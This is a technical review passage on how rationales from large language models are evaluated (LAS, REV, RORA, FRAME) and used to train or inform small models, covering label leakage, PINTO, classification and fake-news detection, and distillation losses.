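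To check the observer, three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated with the observer's at 0.53, and most of the disagreements were over leaks that the observer had missed. For the effect of individual rationales, the correlation was only 0.29. LAS is therefore of some use when averaged over thousands of rationales, but it would be a poor way to choose which ones to keep. It was also hard to improve by training. When Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped the observer without leaking, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

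### From accuracy to information

Accuracy measures only whether the observer's top choice is right. If a rationale raises the observer's probability for the correct answer from 0.55 to 0.95, accuracy doesn't change. Two later metrics, REV and RORA, measure the change in probability, and both are based on V-information.

The measure is based on surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to the correct answer. This is the same formula as the usual training loss. An observer that gives the answer a probability of 0.4 has a surprise of 0.916. If reading a rationale raises that probability to 0.8, the surprise falls to 0.223, so the rationale carried 0.693 units of information about the answer. In information theory, the average surprise over many examples is the entropy of the label, and the average reduction in surprise from a text is its mutual information with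 the label.

Those definitions assume an ideal observer that knows the true probabilities and has unlimited computing power. To such an observer, a rationale written in a breakable code is as informative as one in plain English. Real models can't use everything that is there in principle, so V-information replaces the ideal observer with the best one from a limited family of models, *V*. The family might be every model that fine-tuning T5-large could produce. Write *H_V(Y | B)* for the lowest average surprise at the label *Y* that any model in the family can reach when it sees some background text *B*. The V-information that a rationale *R* adds is

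*I_V(R → Y | B)* = *H_V(Y | B)* − *H_V(Y | R, B)*

In practice, researchers fine-tune one model that takes *B* as input and another that takes *B* and *R*, then compare the probability each assigns to the correct answer on test examples. The difference can be negative for a single example if the rationale lowers the probability of the correct answer.

*B* determines what counts as already known. If *B* is the question, the result is a finer-grained version of simulatability with the same weakness, because a rationale that states the answer removes all the surprise.

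### REV: comparing with a restatement of the answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, choose a *B* that already contains the answer. For each question, a program combines the question and the label into a statement. For the pen question it might be "People use a blotter to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen." Chen and colleagues call this a vacuous rationale, and REV measures what the real rationale adds to it:

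1. Fine-tune one T5-large model to predict the gold label from the vacuous rationale.
2. Fine-tune another to predict it from the vacuous rationale and a human-written one together.
3. For each rationale under test, take the logarithm of the probability that the second model gives the label, and subtract the same quantity for the first model.

The statement given to the first model contains the answer, but neither model sees the original question or its choices. The first model must work out which part of the statement was the answer, and it could wrongly pick "fountain pen". A rationale about how blotting paper soaks up ink would help the second model choose correctly. The score is positive if the rationale added support for the label, near zero if it only repeated what the statement already contained, and negative if it supported a different label.

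The researchers compared REV with LAS and with gold-label simulatability on ECQA. The vacuous rationales scored high on both older metrics. They score low on REV by construction, so the comparison with human judgment is better evidence. Crowd workers judged rationales from four sources for 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did, while the older metrics swapped the bottom two, but agreement on the order of four sources is weak evidence for a metric.

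REV measures how well a rationale supports the answer given with it, whether or not that answer is correct. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model from Google, answered 59%, but their rationales had similar average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99. This limitation matters less when researchers have already discarded the rationales that reach a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also note that REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is factually true, and that its scores depend on the quality of the human rationales used to train the evaluating models.

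A bigger problem arises when the set of labels is fixed. In natural language inference, the vacuous rationale might be "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", which makes it nearly obvious that the label is entailment. The first model then has almost no surprise left for any rationale to remove. Human explanations scored 0.08 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.79 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to explanations that follow a template and give no reasons, but it could also result from the first model already being nearly certain of the label.

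### RORA: making the evaluator ignore leaking words

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to REV and keeps the question as the background *B*. It trains the evaluating model to ignore leakage. For example, if the question is whether a pear would sink in water and the label is "no", the rationale "Pears are less dense than water. Less dense objects float. The answer is no." leaks the label in its last sentence.

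The first step is to find the leaking words. Jiang and colleagues train a model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and they keep it very simple so that it picks up shortcuts and can't follow the reasoning. Integrated gradients, a standard technique, then estimates how much each word contributed to the model's predictions across the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaking, which here would include the final "no".

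Next, a T5-base model trained to fill in blanks rewrites those words once for each possible label. One copy of the pear rationale ends in "no" and another in "yes", but the gold label stays "no" for both. The sentences about density stay the same because the model would fill them in the same way whatever the label. Jiang and colleagues considered blanking out the leaking words instead, but found that the grammar around a blank can reveal the missing word, such as "not".

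The evaluating model then trains on all the copies together. A penalty called invariant risk minimization discourages it from relying on anything whose link to the label changes from one copy to another. For each copy *e* of the dataset, the training objective adds

*L_e* + λ × (slope of *L_e* when the model's output is scaled up or down)²

where *L_e* is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero only if rescaling the output wouldn't improve the fit to that copy, so the penalty pushes toward a model that is right for every copy at once. In the pear example, "yes" and "no" stop being reliable and the density sentences remain so.

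The score is the average log-probability this model assigns to the gold label, minus the same average for a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the metrics on StrategyQA with rationales whose quality they controlled. The original rationales list relevant facts. A good metric should score them about the same with or without "The answer is True" appended, and should score rationales that only state or restate the answer much lower.

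| Metric | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Restated question and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Gold-label simulatability | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA works as intended. The rows use different scales, so only the order within a row is meaningful. REV also ranked the four kinds of rationale sensibly on ECQA, where each question has its own choices, which fits the idea that REV fails when the set of labels is fixed. But Jiang and colleagues also found on ECQA that a rationale can score highly under REV by merely repeating the question, because REV's models aren't given the question.

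RORA's advantage is less clear for model-written rationales. People rated rationales that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions, and their ratings ranked the models in that order. RORA gave the same order, but so did plain gold-label simulatability. For individual rationales, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, so RORA's scores account for about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

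RORA's scores also depend on the choice of λ. With λ at 1, appending the answer to the facts still clearly changes their score, and values above about 100 push all the scores toward zero, though results were stable over a fairly wide range in between. RORA's first step may also treat the words that express a good reason as leakage if the reason is so simple that even the weak model can use it.

### Testing the metrics themselves

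Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, set out three checks that any simulatability metric should pass. Each uses the model's predicted label itself as a rationale, because nothing can agree with the label more fully:

- The bare label should score higher than any other rationale.
- Rewording it without changing the meaning should barely move the score, and changing the meaning should move it a lot.
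- Its score shouldn't depend on how accurate the explained model is, or on whether a particular answer was right.

They applied the checks to four kinds of observer on e-SNLI and both releases of CommonsenseQA. The first was the explained model itself. The second and third were separate pretrained T5-base models, one trained to predict gold labels and the other to predict the explained model's answers. The fourth was also trained to predict the explained model's answers, but it started from random parameters.

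No observer was best on all three checks. On e-SNLI, the pretrained observer of the model's answers gained only 9.1 points from seeing the label, presumably because it could already predict most answers from the question. The observer without pretraining gained 54.8. Its score for the bare label was also much steadier, differing by 1.9 points between questions the model got right and wrong, compared with 33.0 for the pretrained observer. But on the three-choice CommonsenseQA, changing the label's meaning moved the score of the observer without pretraining by only 26 points, compared with 83 for the observer trained on gold labels.

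Chan and colleagues conclude that pretraining the observer confounds the measurement, because the result then mixes the rationale's contribution with what the observer had already learned. For choosing training text, though, the measurement should include the effect of prior learning, because the small models in these experiments are pretrained and may not benefit from a rationale that repeats what they have already learned.

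The bare label is the best possible rationale in *FRAME*, but it should score close to zero under REV and RORA. In practice, REV gave it a high score on StrategyQA. The intended scores differ because FRAME tests whether a metric detects agreement between a rationale and a label, while REV and RORA try to measure what the rationale adds beyond that agreement. Chan and colleagues accept that the bare label reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and recommend that research move on from this kind of metric.

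### What helps a person

Leakage also affects human ratings, which limits their use as a standard for these scores. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers. LAS didn't predict the ratings well. The best predictor was whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. People tended to rate explanations that gave the answer away slightly higher, by about 0.14 to 0.19 points on a five-point scale.

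Comparing a rationale with a text that only restates the question and answer avoids part of this problem. Sun and colleagues wrote such restatements for 100 questions and asked people which text they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge, such as a child. People preferred the ECQA explanation in 73% of cases and the restatement in 9%. When the explanation came from CoS-E, they rejected both texts in 92% of cases. Both texts usually contained the answer, so the preference for ECQA suggests that its extra content matters to people.

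Even careful ratings don't measure whether a rationale's claims are true. Jiang and colleagues told raters not to use their own knowledge to judge factual accuracy, and RORA doesn't check it either, so a fluent rationale built on a false fact could score well on both. People's ratings of a reasoning trace also may not match how much a student model learns from it.

### Taking the rationale away at test time

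*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to measuring what matters for training. A student model learns to predict a teacher model's answers, and it sees the teacher's explanations during training but not at test time. The value of the explanations is the student's accuracy minus that of a student trained without them. If the student trained with explanations matches the teacher on 84% of new inputs and the other student on 80%, the explanations are worth 4 percentage points.

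This prevents leakage at test time, because the student has no text to read the answer from. Restating a label also doesn't raise a rationale's score, since both students already train on the labels. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues describe their measure as harder to game than earlier ones.

Leakage can still occur during training, and its harm depends on where the explanation is placed. A student given rationales in its input can learn to copy the answer from them and neglect the question. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a T5-base model trained with shuffled ECQA explanations for every question scored 96.6% when it had them at test time and 38.1% when it didn't. A model trained without explanations scored 57.0%. By this test, the explanations would be worth about −19 points, although they are the ones that people liked. When only 5% of the training questions had explanations,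 the model scored 54.1% without them at test time, so it had kept most of its ability to answer alone.

A negative value like that reflects the training arrangement as much as the text. The students in *Evaluating Explanations* either learned to predict explanations as an extra task or learned to direct their attention (the weights by which a model draws on different words) toward the parts of the input that the explanations marked. They didn't read the explanations as input. Attention training worked better, especially when there was little data. But the paper mainly studies explanations that highlight words in the input, so its results may not carry over to free-text explanations.

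The design itself does carry over if gold labels replace the teacher's answers. It then becomes the comparison that many distillation experiments already make, between a student trained with rationales and one trained without. This is the most direct measure of usefulness for training, but each score requires training at least two students, and often more, since results can vary as widely between runs as they did in Lee and colleagues' small-student experiment. The comparison also gives only a single number for a whole set of rationales and one particular student.

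A score that predicted this gain with little compute would be very useful, but Hase, Chen, Jiang and their colleagues validated LAS, REV and RORA mainly against human judgment and artificial rationales, and didn't test whether students learn more from high-scoring text. Some newer measures target the training result more directly. Lee and colleagues' answer-first rate tracked the harm from answer-conditioned solutions across eight models, and the rank-surprisal ratio scores a teacher's text using the probabilities assigned to it by the student that will train on it.

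## How does a small model learn to read rationales as input?

A small model that receives a rationale with every question has to use the text without relying on it blindly. Sun and colleagues' T5-base relied on good and bad rationales alike. PINTO, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, adds training meant to make the small model use rationales more carefully, and its published controls are detailed enough to check how well that worked. The paper is out of date as a guide to what models can do. GPT-NeoX, the frozen model that writes the rationales, answered only 38.41% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly when prompted to reason and answer by itself. T5-base, with about a ninetieth of the parameters, reached 58.68% after fine-tuning on the questions and labels alone.

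### One rationale for each choice

Wang and colleagues avoid using one rationale per question because a rationale usually reveals the answer it supports. To write only one, the large model has to pick an answer first, which they call an "early decision", and the small model can then do little except recover that answer from the text. If GPT-NeoX had picked the same answers it gave when answering alone, its rationales would have supported a wrong choice on about 62% of CommonsenseQA questions.

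When the large model writes a rationale for every choice, the small model has to decide which choice is right. This helps only if the rationales for right and wrong choices differ in a way the small model can detect. Wang and colleagues assume they do, since it should be hard to find accurate knowledge that supports a wrong answer.

One StrategyQA question is whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. When prompted to support "yes", GPT-NeoX wrote that astronauts have died in space and cited the Challenger explosion, which is evidence for "no". When prompted to support "no", it wrote that Yuri Gagarin was the first astronaut to die, in a plane crash, which is irrelevant to the question. T5-base answered "yes" after ordinary training on such rationales, but correctly answered "no" after PINTO's training.

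GPT-NeoX's rationales were better than its answers. Human raters compared 100 of its CommonsenseQA rationales with human-written ones. They scored the two almost equally for factual accuracy (0.91 against 0.94) but rated GPT-NeoX's rationales as less complete (0.65 against 0.82).

### From token probabilities to an answer

For each choice *aᵢ*, a program computes how probable its text would be as T5-base's output, given the question *q*, the full list of choices *A* and the rationale *rᵢ*. The plausibility score is the average log-probability of the choice's tokens:

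ρᵢ = (1/*nᵢ*) Σⱼ log *P*(*tᵢⱼ* | earlier tokens of *aᵢ*, *q*, *A*, *rᵢ*)

Here *nᵢ* is the number of tokens in the choice and *tᵢⱼ* is the *j*th of them. Averaging keeps "calligrapher's hand" from losing to "blotter" merely because it has more tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*aᵢ*) = exp(ρᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ρₖ)

Suppose "blotter" splits into two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The logarithms are −0.22 and −0.69, so their mean, ρ, is −0.46, and exp(ρ) is 0.63. If exp(ρ) is 0.05 for each of the other four choices, the probability of "blotter" is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.20), or 0.76.

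The standard loss is

*L_std* = −Σᵢ *Q*(*aᵢ*) log *P*(*aᵢ*)

where *Q* is 1 for the gold label and 0 for every other choice. Only the gold label's term survives, so the loss in the example is −log 0.76, or 0.27.

### Training on damaged rationales

This loss can fall without T5-base using the rationales at all, because the questions and choices contain shortcuts of their own. Wang and colleagues therefore add counterfactual regularization, a second loss that they compute on damaged rationales. They damage them in two ways:

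- Masking blocks the model's attention to the rationale, which leaves it only the question and choices. Wang and colleagues don't use the usual mask tokens, because T5's pretraining taught it to fill those in.
- Replacement swaps 30% of the rationale's tokens for random ones from the model's vocabulary, to imitate a reader that misunderstands the text.

Each training batch gets one kind of damage, with equal chances. The small model should be less sure of its answer when the rationale is missing or garbled, so the target for these examples is softer:

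*Q′*(*aᵢ*) = (1 − ε) *Q*(*aᵢ*) + ε *U*(*aᵢ*)

*U* spreads the probability evenly over the choices, and the smoothing factor ε sets how much of it to mix in. Take five choices and, for illustration, an ε of 0.5. The target for the correct choice is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and for each other choice it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The counterfactual loss has the same form as the standard one:

*L_c-reg* = −Σᵢ *Q′*(*aᵢ*) log *P′*(*aᵢ*)

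where *P′* is the model's probability when it reads damaged rationales. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.23, while 0.96 for the correct choice and 0.01 for each of the others gives 1.87. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, which pushes the model toward certainty when the rationale is intact and toward 0.6 when it isn't.

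PINTO gives the correct choice the highest target probability even when the rationale is masked. Its training therefore teaches the model to be less confident in its answer when a rationale is bad, but not to change that answer.

### How much accuracy improved

Wang and colleagues compared PINTO with the large models alone, with two kinds of distillation from GPT-NeoX, and with three other ways of training T5-base to use rationales as input. In NILE, the rationales come from a 3-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human rationales. Ordinary training uses GPT-NeoX's rationales and only the standard loss. Question dropout sometimes removes the question during training so that the model has to rely on the rationale. Each cell below gives accuracy, then leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

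| Method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, no rationales | 58.68 / – | 58.12 / – | 55.85 / – | 35.58 / – |
| GPT-NeoX alone | 38.41 / 11.66 | 55.31 / 1.09 | 33.80 / 14.67 | 32.61 / 32.01 |
| GPT-3 alone | 73.50 / 1.38 | 66.53 / 0.60 | – | – |
| Explain-first distillation | 51.97 / 11.30 | 50.20 / 1.29 | 48.90 / 13.76 | 33.34 / 31.82 |
| Label-first distillation | 55.77 / 6.86 | 54.61 / −2.68 | 50.25 / 12.30 | 34.53 / 18.48 |
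| NILE | 57.60 / 18.23 | 57.31 / 2.17 | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 59.48 / 18.75 | 57.11 / 1.50 | 56.65 / 17.03 | 37.50 / 37.91 |
| Question dropout | 59.64 / 20.40 | 51.45 / 0.62 | 57.55 / 18.76 | 35.37 / 37.54 |
| PINTO | 61.67 / 24.22 | 60.87 / 3.35 | 58.85 / 18.02 | 37.82 / 38.98 |
| PINTO, masking only | 60.46 / 17.44 | 59.12 / 1.74 | 58.35 / 13.06 | 37.39 / 34.06 |
| PINTO, replacement only | 60.38 / 22.54 | 58.72 / 2.11 | 58.10 / 18.01 | 37.47 / 34.61 |

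On CommonsenseQA, ordinary training on the rationales added 0.80 points of accuracy, and the counterfactual loss added another 2.19. These gains amount to about 10 and 27 of the 1,221 test questions, which came from the official development set. The gains are small but probably not due to random variation between training runs, since accuracy over four runs had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points or less. On StrategyQA, the standard deviation was above 2.5 points, so PINTO's lead of 2.75 points over using no rationales could easily be noise. On QASC, the counterfactual loss added only 0.32 points to the gain from ordinary training.

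Changing the small model improved accuracy much more than adding rationales did. RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, scored 71.44% on CommonsenseQA without rationales, nearly 13 points above T5-base. Ordinary training on rationales raised its score to 73.98%, and PINTO raised it to 74.73%, so most of this model's gain came from simply having the rationales. On OpenBookQA, the corresponding scores were 66.4%, 69.9% and 72.6%.

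PINTO also helped somewhat when Wang and colleagues trained T5-base on one dataset and tested it on another:

| Trained on, then tested on | Guessing | No rationales | Ordinary training | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | 25 | 32.05 | 31.05 | 34.90 |
| CommonsenseQA, QASC | 12.5 | 39.17 | 40.04 | 42.25 |
| OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 24.87 | 25.37 | 27.66 |
| QASC, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 45.74 | 47.71 | 48.03 |
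| QASC, OpenBookQA | 25 | 34.90 | 34.50 | 35.75 |

PINTO scores highest in every row, beating the baseline without rationales by 0.9 to 3.1 points, which is about as much as it gained within a single dataset. Several of these scores are too close to guessing for a system to be of much use. PINTO also led at each amount of CommonsenseQA training data that Wang and colleagues tried, with a larger lead when data was scarce.

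### Where the gain comes from

Using a larger model to write the rationales barely improved PINTO's accuracy, which suggests that the rationales carried little of the large model's knowledge to the small one. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 61.10% with rationales from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), 60.73% with GPT-J (6 billion), 61.67% with GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and 61.32% with GPT-3 (175 billion). LAS rose from 14.63 with GPT-2 to about 24 with GPT-NeoX and GPT-3, so their rationales matched the small model's answers better, but hardly more of those answers were right. GPT-3 answered 73.50% of the questions correctly when prompted alone, so it had a good deal of relevant knowledge that T5-base didn't get from its rationales.

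Wang and colleagues' ablations, which each used only one kind of damage, also suggest that some of the gain depends little on reading the rationales. With masking alone, T5-base was more accurate than with ordinary training on three of the four datasets, but its LAS fell on three of the four. On CommonsenseQA, replacement alone gave a much higher LAS than masking alone at almost the same accuracy. Masking was slightly more accurate than replacement on every dataset except QASC, although Wang and colleagues conclude that replacement tends to be better for both accuracy and faithfulness.

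Masked examples in effect give the model extra practice on the bare question with a softened label. Softening labels is a common way to reduce overfitting, and it can raise accuracy without rationales. Wang and colleagues don't include the obvious control, a T5-base trained with softened labels and no damaged rationales.

Their stress test gives better evidence that the content of the rationales matters. They had GPT-NeoX write rationales for a different, randomly chosen question paired with the original answer choices, then gave those rationales to the small model. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy dropped by 2.62 points with PINTO, 2.06 with question dropout and 0.88 with ordinary training. On OpenBookQA, the drops were 1.55, 0.55 and 0.35 points.

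PINTO's training therefore made the model about three times as sensitive to wrong rationales on CommonsenseQA, but its sensitivity had been very low before. When every rationale was swapped for one written for another question, it answered about 32 fewer of the 1,221 questions correctly and still scored about 59%, slightly above T5-base without rationales. The test is fairly mild, because each rationale still concerned the right choice, and a sentence about what blotters do might fit the real question by chance. Even so, most of PINTO's answers on this dataset seem to come from the question and choices.

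When Wang and colleagues gave the trained models human-written ECQA rationales, accuracy generally rose, and PINTO gained the most. They present this as a way to correct a model's mistakes by improving its rationales. But the people who wrote those rationales knew the correct answers, so leaked answers may account for much of the rise.

### Large gains in classification, and a leak

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. The study used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from HealthFC, each claim paired with sentences of medical evidence that support it, refute it or leave it open. Four large models (GPT-4o mini, Mixtral, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-70B) explained every item, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Four small classifiers from the BERT family then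 received the explanations in both training and testing.

On e-SNLI, the generated explanations raised the four classifiers' average accuracy by 8 to 19 points, depending on the prompt and the model that wrote them. Human explanations raised it by 29 points. On HealthFC, the generated explanations added 4 to 7 points and human ones less than 3. The classifiers trained on only about 670 examples for e-SNLI and 600 for HealthFC, which left a lot of room for improvement.

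The prompts, however, included the gold label for every example, including those later used for testing. They also instructed the large model not to state or hint at the label in its explanation, but it didn't always comply. For example, the claim that masks can reduce coronavirus infections is labeled "supported". Llama3 wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", and Mixtral began by writing that the first sentence supports the claim. Explanations from these two models also produced the three largest gains on HealthFC, of 7.0, 6.0 and 5.6 points, but one sample explanation per model and prompt is weak evidence of how often they revealed the label.

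Dhaini and colleagues also gave the explanations to three large models that had not been trained on them. On e-SNLI, the generated explanations lowered these models' accuracy by 7 to 16 points, while human explanations raised it by about 15. This makes it unlikely that crude leakage fully accounts for the small classifiers' results, since a large model would probably have noticed a label stated outright. Subtler leakage could still produce the pattern. If a writer tends to use "implies" for one label and "does not specify" for another, a classifier can learn that association from a few hundred examples, while a model without that training wouldn't know it. Dhaini and colleagues suggest instead that the small classifiers learned to use the information in the explanations, but the results are consistent with both accounts.

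Randomly chosen explanations did worse than the real ones, but this control cannot rule out label leakage, because a random explanation may leak the wrong label as well as give the wrong reasons. Training a classifier on the explanations alone would show how much they reveal about the label, as would writing the test explanations without it. Until someone runs such a test, leakage could account for much of the gain. The figures also overstate what a working system could achieve, because a new claim has no gold label to put in the prompt.

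### Reading explanations written without the label

Fake-news detection is a fairer test because in several systems the large model analyzes an article without being told whether it is genuine. In *FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier reads an article along with a large model's summary of the event and commonsense rationale about whether it is plausible. Macro F1 on the Chinese dataset Weibo21 was 0.725 for GPT-3.5 alone, 0.753 for BERT alone and 0.767 for BERT with rationales. On GossipCop, an English dataset, the scores were 0.702, 0.765 and 0.777. The rationales therefore improved BERT by 1.2 to 1.4 points, even though GPT-3.5 alone was worse at the task than BERT.

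FactGuard itself scored 0.801 and 0.805. Without the component that learns how much weight to give the large model's text for each article, its scores fell to 0.778 and 0.780. The rationale and the summary worked best together. On Weibo21, the article alone gave 0.768, adding only the summary gave 0.770, and adding only the rationale gave 0.772. These results come from a single random seed, so the small differences may not replicate.

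Rationales can also make a detector worse. In *DiFaR*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors of false news that includes images on four datasets, using rationales from four earlier methods. In 32 of the 48 combinations, the detector was less accurate with the rationales than without them. Many of the individual differences are within the variation between test splits, but the simplest detector, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, did worse in all 16 of its combinations.

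Wan and colleagues then changed the rationales by having GPT-4o analyze each item under five prompts, which covered sentiment, propaganda techniques, the objects in the image, a description of the image, and whether image and text agree. A filter kept the half of the sentences best supported by Wikipedia and the half most similar to the article. With these rationales, accuracy rose in 10 of 12 combinations of detector and dataset, in the best case from 83.2% to 90.4%. With rationales from a single generic prompt, two of the three detectors were less accurate on the FineFake dataset than without rationales.

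As in PINTO, the choice of large model made little difference. Replacing GPT-4o with InternVL, an open model that is weaker at this task on its own, changed accuracy on FineFake by between −1.4 and +0.4 points. Filtering helped the detectors but seems to have made the rationales less useful to people. Three misinformation experts preferred the unfiltered five-prompt rationales to those from a single prompt, but this preference weakened after filtering and in some cases reversed.

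Other systems, like PINTO, have a large model write a rationale for each possible label, but they also give the small model the large model's verdict. In *CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a large model uses retrieved Wikipedia passages to write one rationale for why a claim is true and another for why it is false, then judges which is stronger. The small model always receives the favored rationale first, so it can learn how much to rely on that judgment. This brings back a mild form of the early decision that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

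Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, go further and put the large model's chosen label in the small model's input. The task is to decide whether a tweet favors a target, opposes it, is neutral or (in two of the three datasets) is irrelevant to it, for targets that the classifier hasn't seen in training. Their BERT-based classifier, KIRP, also reads an explanation for each stance. F1 scores on three datasets, in percent, were:

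| System | Japanese tweets | SemEval-2016 | WT-WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, a small model alone | 71.15 | 47.26 | 59.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4 alone, best prompt | 74.50 | 83.91 | 83.31 |
| KIRP | 79.18 | 84.05 | 84.99 |

On SemEval-2016, KIRP scores 37 points above BERTweet but only 0.14 above DeepSeek-V4. A classifier that only copied a strong large model's labels would score about the same. On the Japanese tweets, however, the small model seems to add something beyond the large model's labels.

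### The cost of every new case

All these small models need new text from the large model for each prediction, and PINTO needs a rationale for every choice, so eight for a QASC question. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-NeoX uses about 90 times as much computation per token as T5-base. GPT-NeoX also needs about 40 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.44 for T5-base. The small model adds little, so the whole system needs about as much computation and memory as the large model alone, or more computation if it needs several rationales per question.

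The large model has to run anyway and could give the answer itself, so the small model is worth adding only if it beats that answer by enough to matter. PINTO beat GPT-NeoX by 23 points on CommonsenseQA, but when GPT-3 wrote the rationales, PINTO scored 12 points below GPT-3 alone. The evidence for adding a small model is stronger in fake news detection, where Wan and colleagues' best results were 4 to 12 points above their best from prompting GPT-4o. Labels there may depend partly on dataset conventions that a classifier learns in fine-tuning. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger large model can leave the small one with little to add.

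A small model can be given rationales in training and run without them afterward, so the large model isn't needed at test time. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, trained RAKSHAK this way to sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six classes, from harmless to extremist. Qwen2.5-14B wrote rationales for 5,000 of the 59,284 training messages, with rarer classes more likely to get one. The researchers attached each rationale to its message and trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small classifier, on the result. At test time, the classifier received only the message.

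RAKSHAK cites Hsieh and colleagues as the precedent, but the student in that work never has rationales in its input, so its input is the same in training and use. The input to RAKSHAK's classifier differs between the two. RAKSHAK's sample rationale also names the label ("indicating Label 1"), so on such an example the classifier can copy the answer and learn little about the message. This would do the most harm in the rare classes, which have the fewest messages to learn from and are the most likely to come with rationales.

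RAKSHAK reached a macro F1 of 0.588 and ranked seventh of 35 teams. A plainer DeBERTa trained on nearly the same messages scored 0.551, but RAKSHAK had two extra training objectives, one that groups messages of the same class together and another that picks out the two rarest classes. Karki and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between training and test, and say they can't tell how much of the gain came from the rationales. The rationales probably didn't help or hurt much, because about 92% of the training messages had none and so looked just like the test messages. Sun and colleagues' T5-base likewise lost little from being tested without rationales when only 5% of its training questions had them.

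He and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training a second classifier, FactGuard-D, that never receives the large model's text. It learns to predict the label from the article alone while also reproducing the internal representation that the full FactGuard computes from the article, summary and rationale. FactGuard-D scored 0.788 on Weibo21 and 0.790 on GossipCop, keeping a little over 60% of the full system's advantage over its article-only version without running a large model.

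## How does a small model learn by writing rationales, and when does it help?

A student that learns to write rationales needs the large model only during training, whereas PINTO's small model also needs it in use. Whether the student becomes more accurate depends on the task and on how the rationales enter the loss. Writing out the steps before the answer can raise accuracy by more than 40 points in arithmetic, but it often lowers accuracy in text classification. If the student trains on rationales but doesn't write them in use, the gains are smaller, but accuracy is less likely to fall.

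### What each loss trains

For a question *x*, a rationale *r* with *n* tokens and a label *y*, the explain-first loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *P*(*rₜ* | *x*, *r₁* … *rₜ₋₁*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

For the fountain pen question, the sum covers each token of "Blotting paper absorbs liquids like ink well", and the last term covers "blotter". The label comes after the rationale, so the rationale can affect it. If a problem takes three calculations, the student can write down each result in the rationale before starting the next calculation.

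However, the label is a small part of this loss. With a 49-token rationale and a one-token label, 98% of the terms reward matching the teacher's wording. *BRIDGE* (2025), a method for training on a limited number of teacher queries, multiplies the label term by an adjustable weight, which can correct the imbalance.

The student also trains only on labels that follow the teacher's rationales, which usually support them, but in use it answers after writing its own rationale, which may be wrong. It can learn to take its answer from the rationale without learning when to ignore the rationale, much as Sun and colleagues' T5-base did with rationales in its input.

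The label-first loss reverses the order:

*L* = −log *P*(*y* | *x*) − Σₜ log *P*(*rₜ* | *x*, *y*, *r₁* … *rₜ₋₁*)

Its first term is the ordinary loss for training on labels alone. The rationale comes after the label and can't change it, so writing rationales can help only by changing the student's parameters during training. For example, training the student to write about absorbing ink after "blotter" may change how it processes later questions about ink.

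The weighted sum treats the label and the rationale as two separate tasks:

*L* = *L_label* + λ *L_rationale*

Here, too, the rationale can affect the label only through the model's parameters. Training code usually averages each loss over its tokens, so when λ is 1, a one-token label counts as much as the whole rationale. Li and colleagues write the weighted loss as α*L_label* + (1 − α)*L_rationale*. An α of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1, and an α of 0.1 to a λ of 9.

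Of the three methods, only explain-first training makes the student slower to answer than training on labels alone. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter student took roughly 0.12 seconds per question without rationales and 40 seconds with them, while a 13-billion-parameter student took roughly 3.5 and 60 seconds. Training with rationales took only about one and a half times as long as training without them.

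### Small gains, and larger ones when labels are scarce

In 2022, Li and colleagues tried the weighted sum with three versions of the rationale task. T5 learned to write the explanation alone, the label and then the explanation, or the explanation and then the label. In testing, they scored only T5's direct answers.

The choice of version made little difference to the gain. Li and colleagues combined each version with three sets of GPT-3 explanations, including some that GPT-3 wrote with the gold label in its prompt. Across the nine combinations, T5-base scored between 63.69% and 64.50% on CommonsenseQA and between 58.68% and 60.68% on OpenBookQA.

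The CommonsenseQA gain may be slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the best of nine values of α on the development set and then reported accuracy on the same questions. The OpenBookQA scores don't have this problem, because they come from a separate test set.

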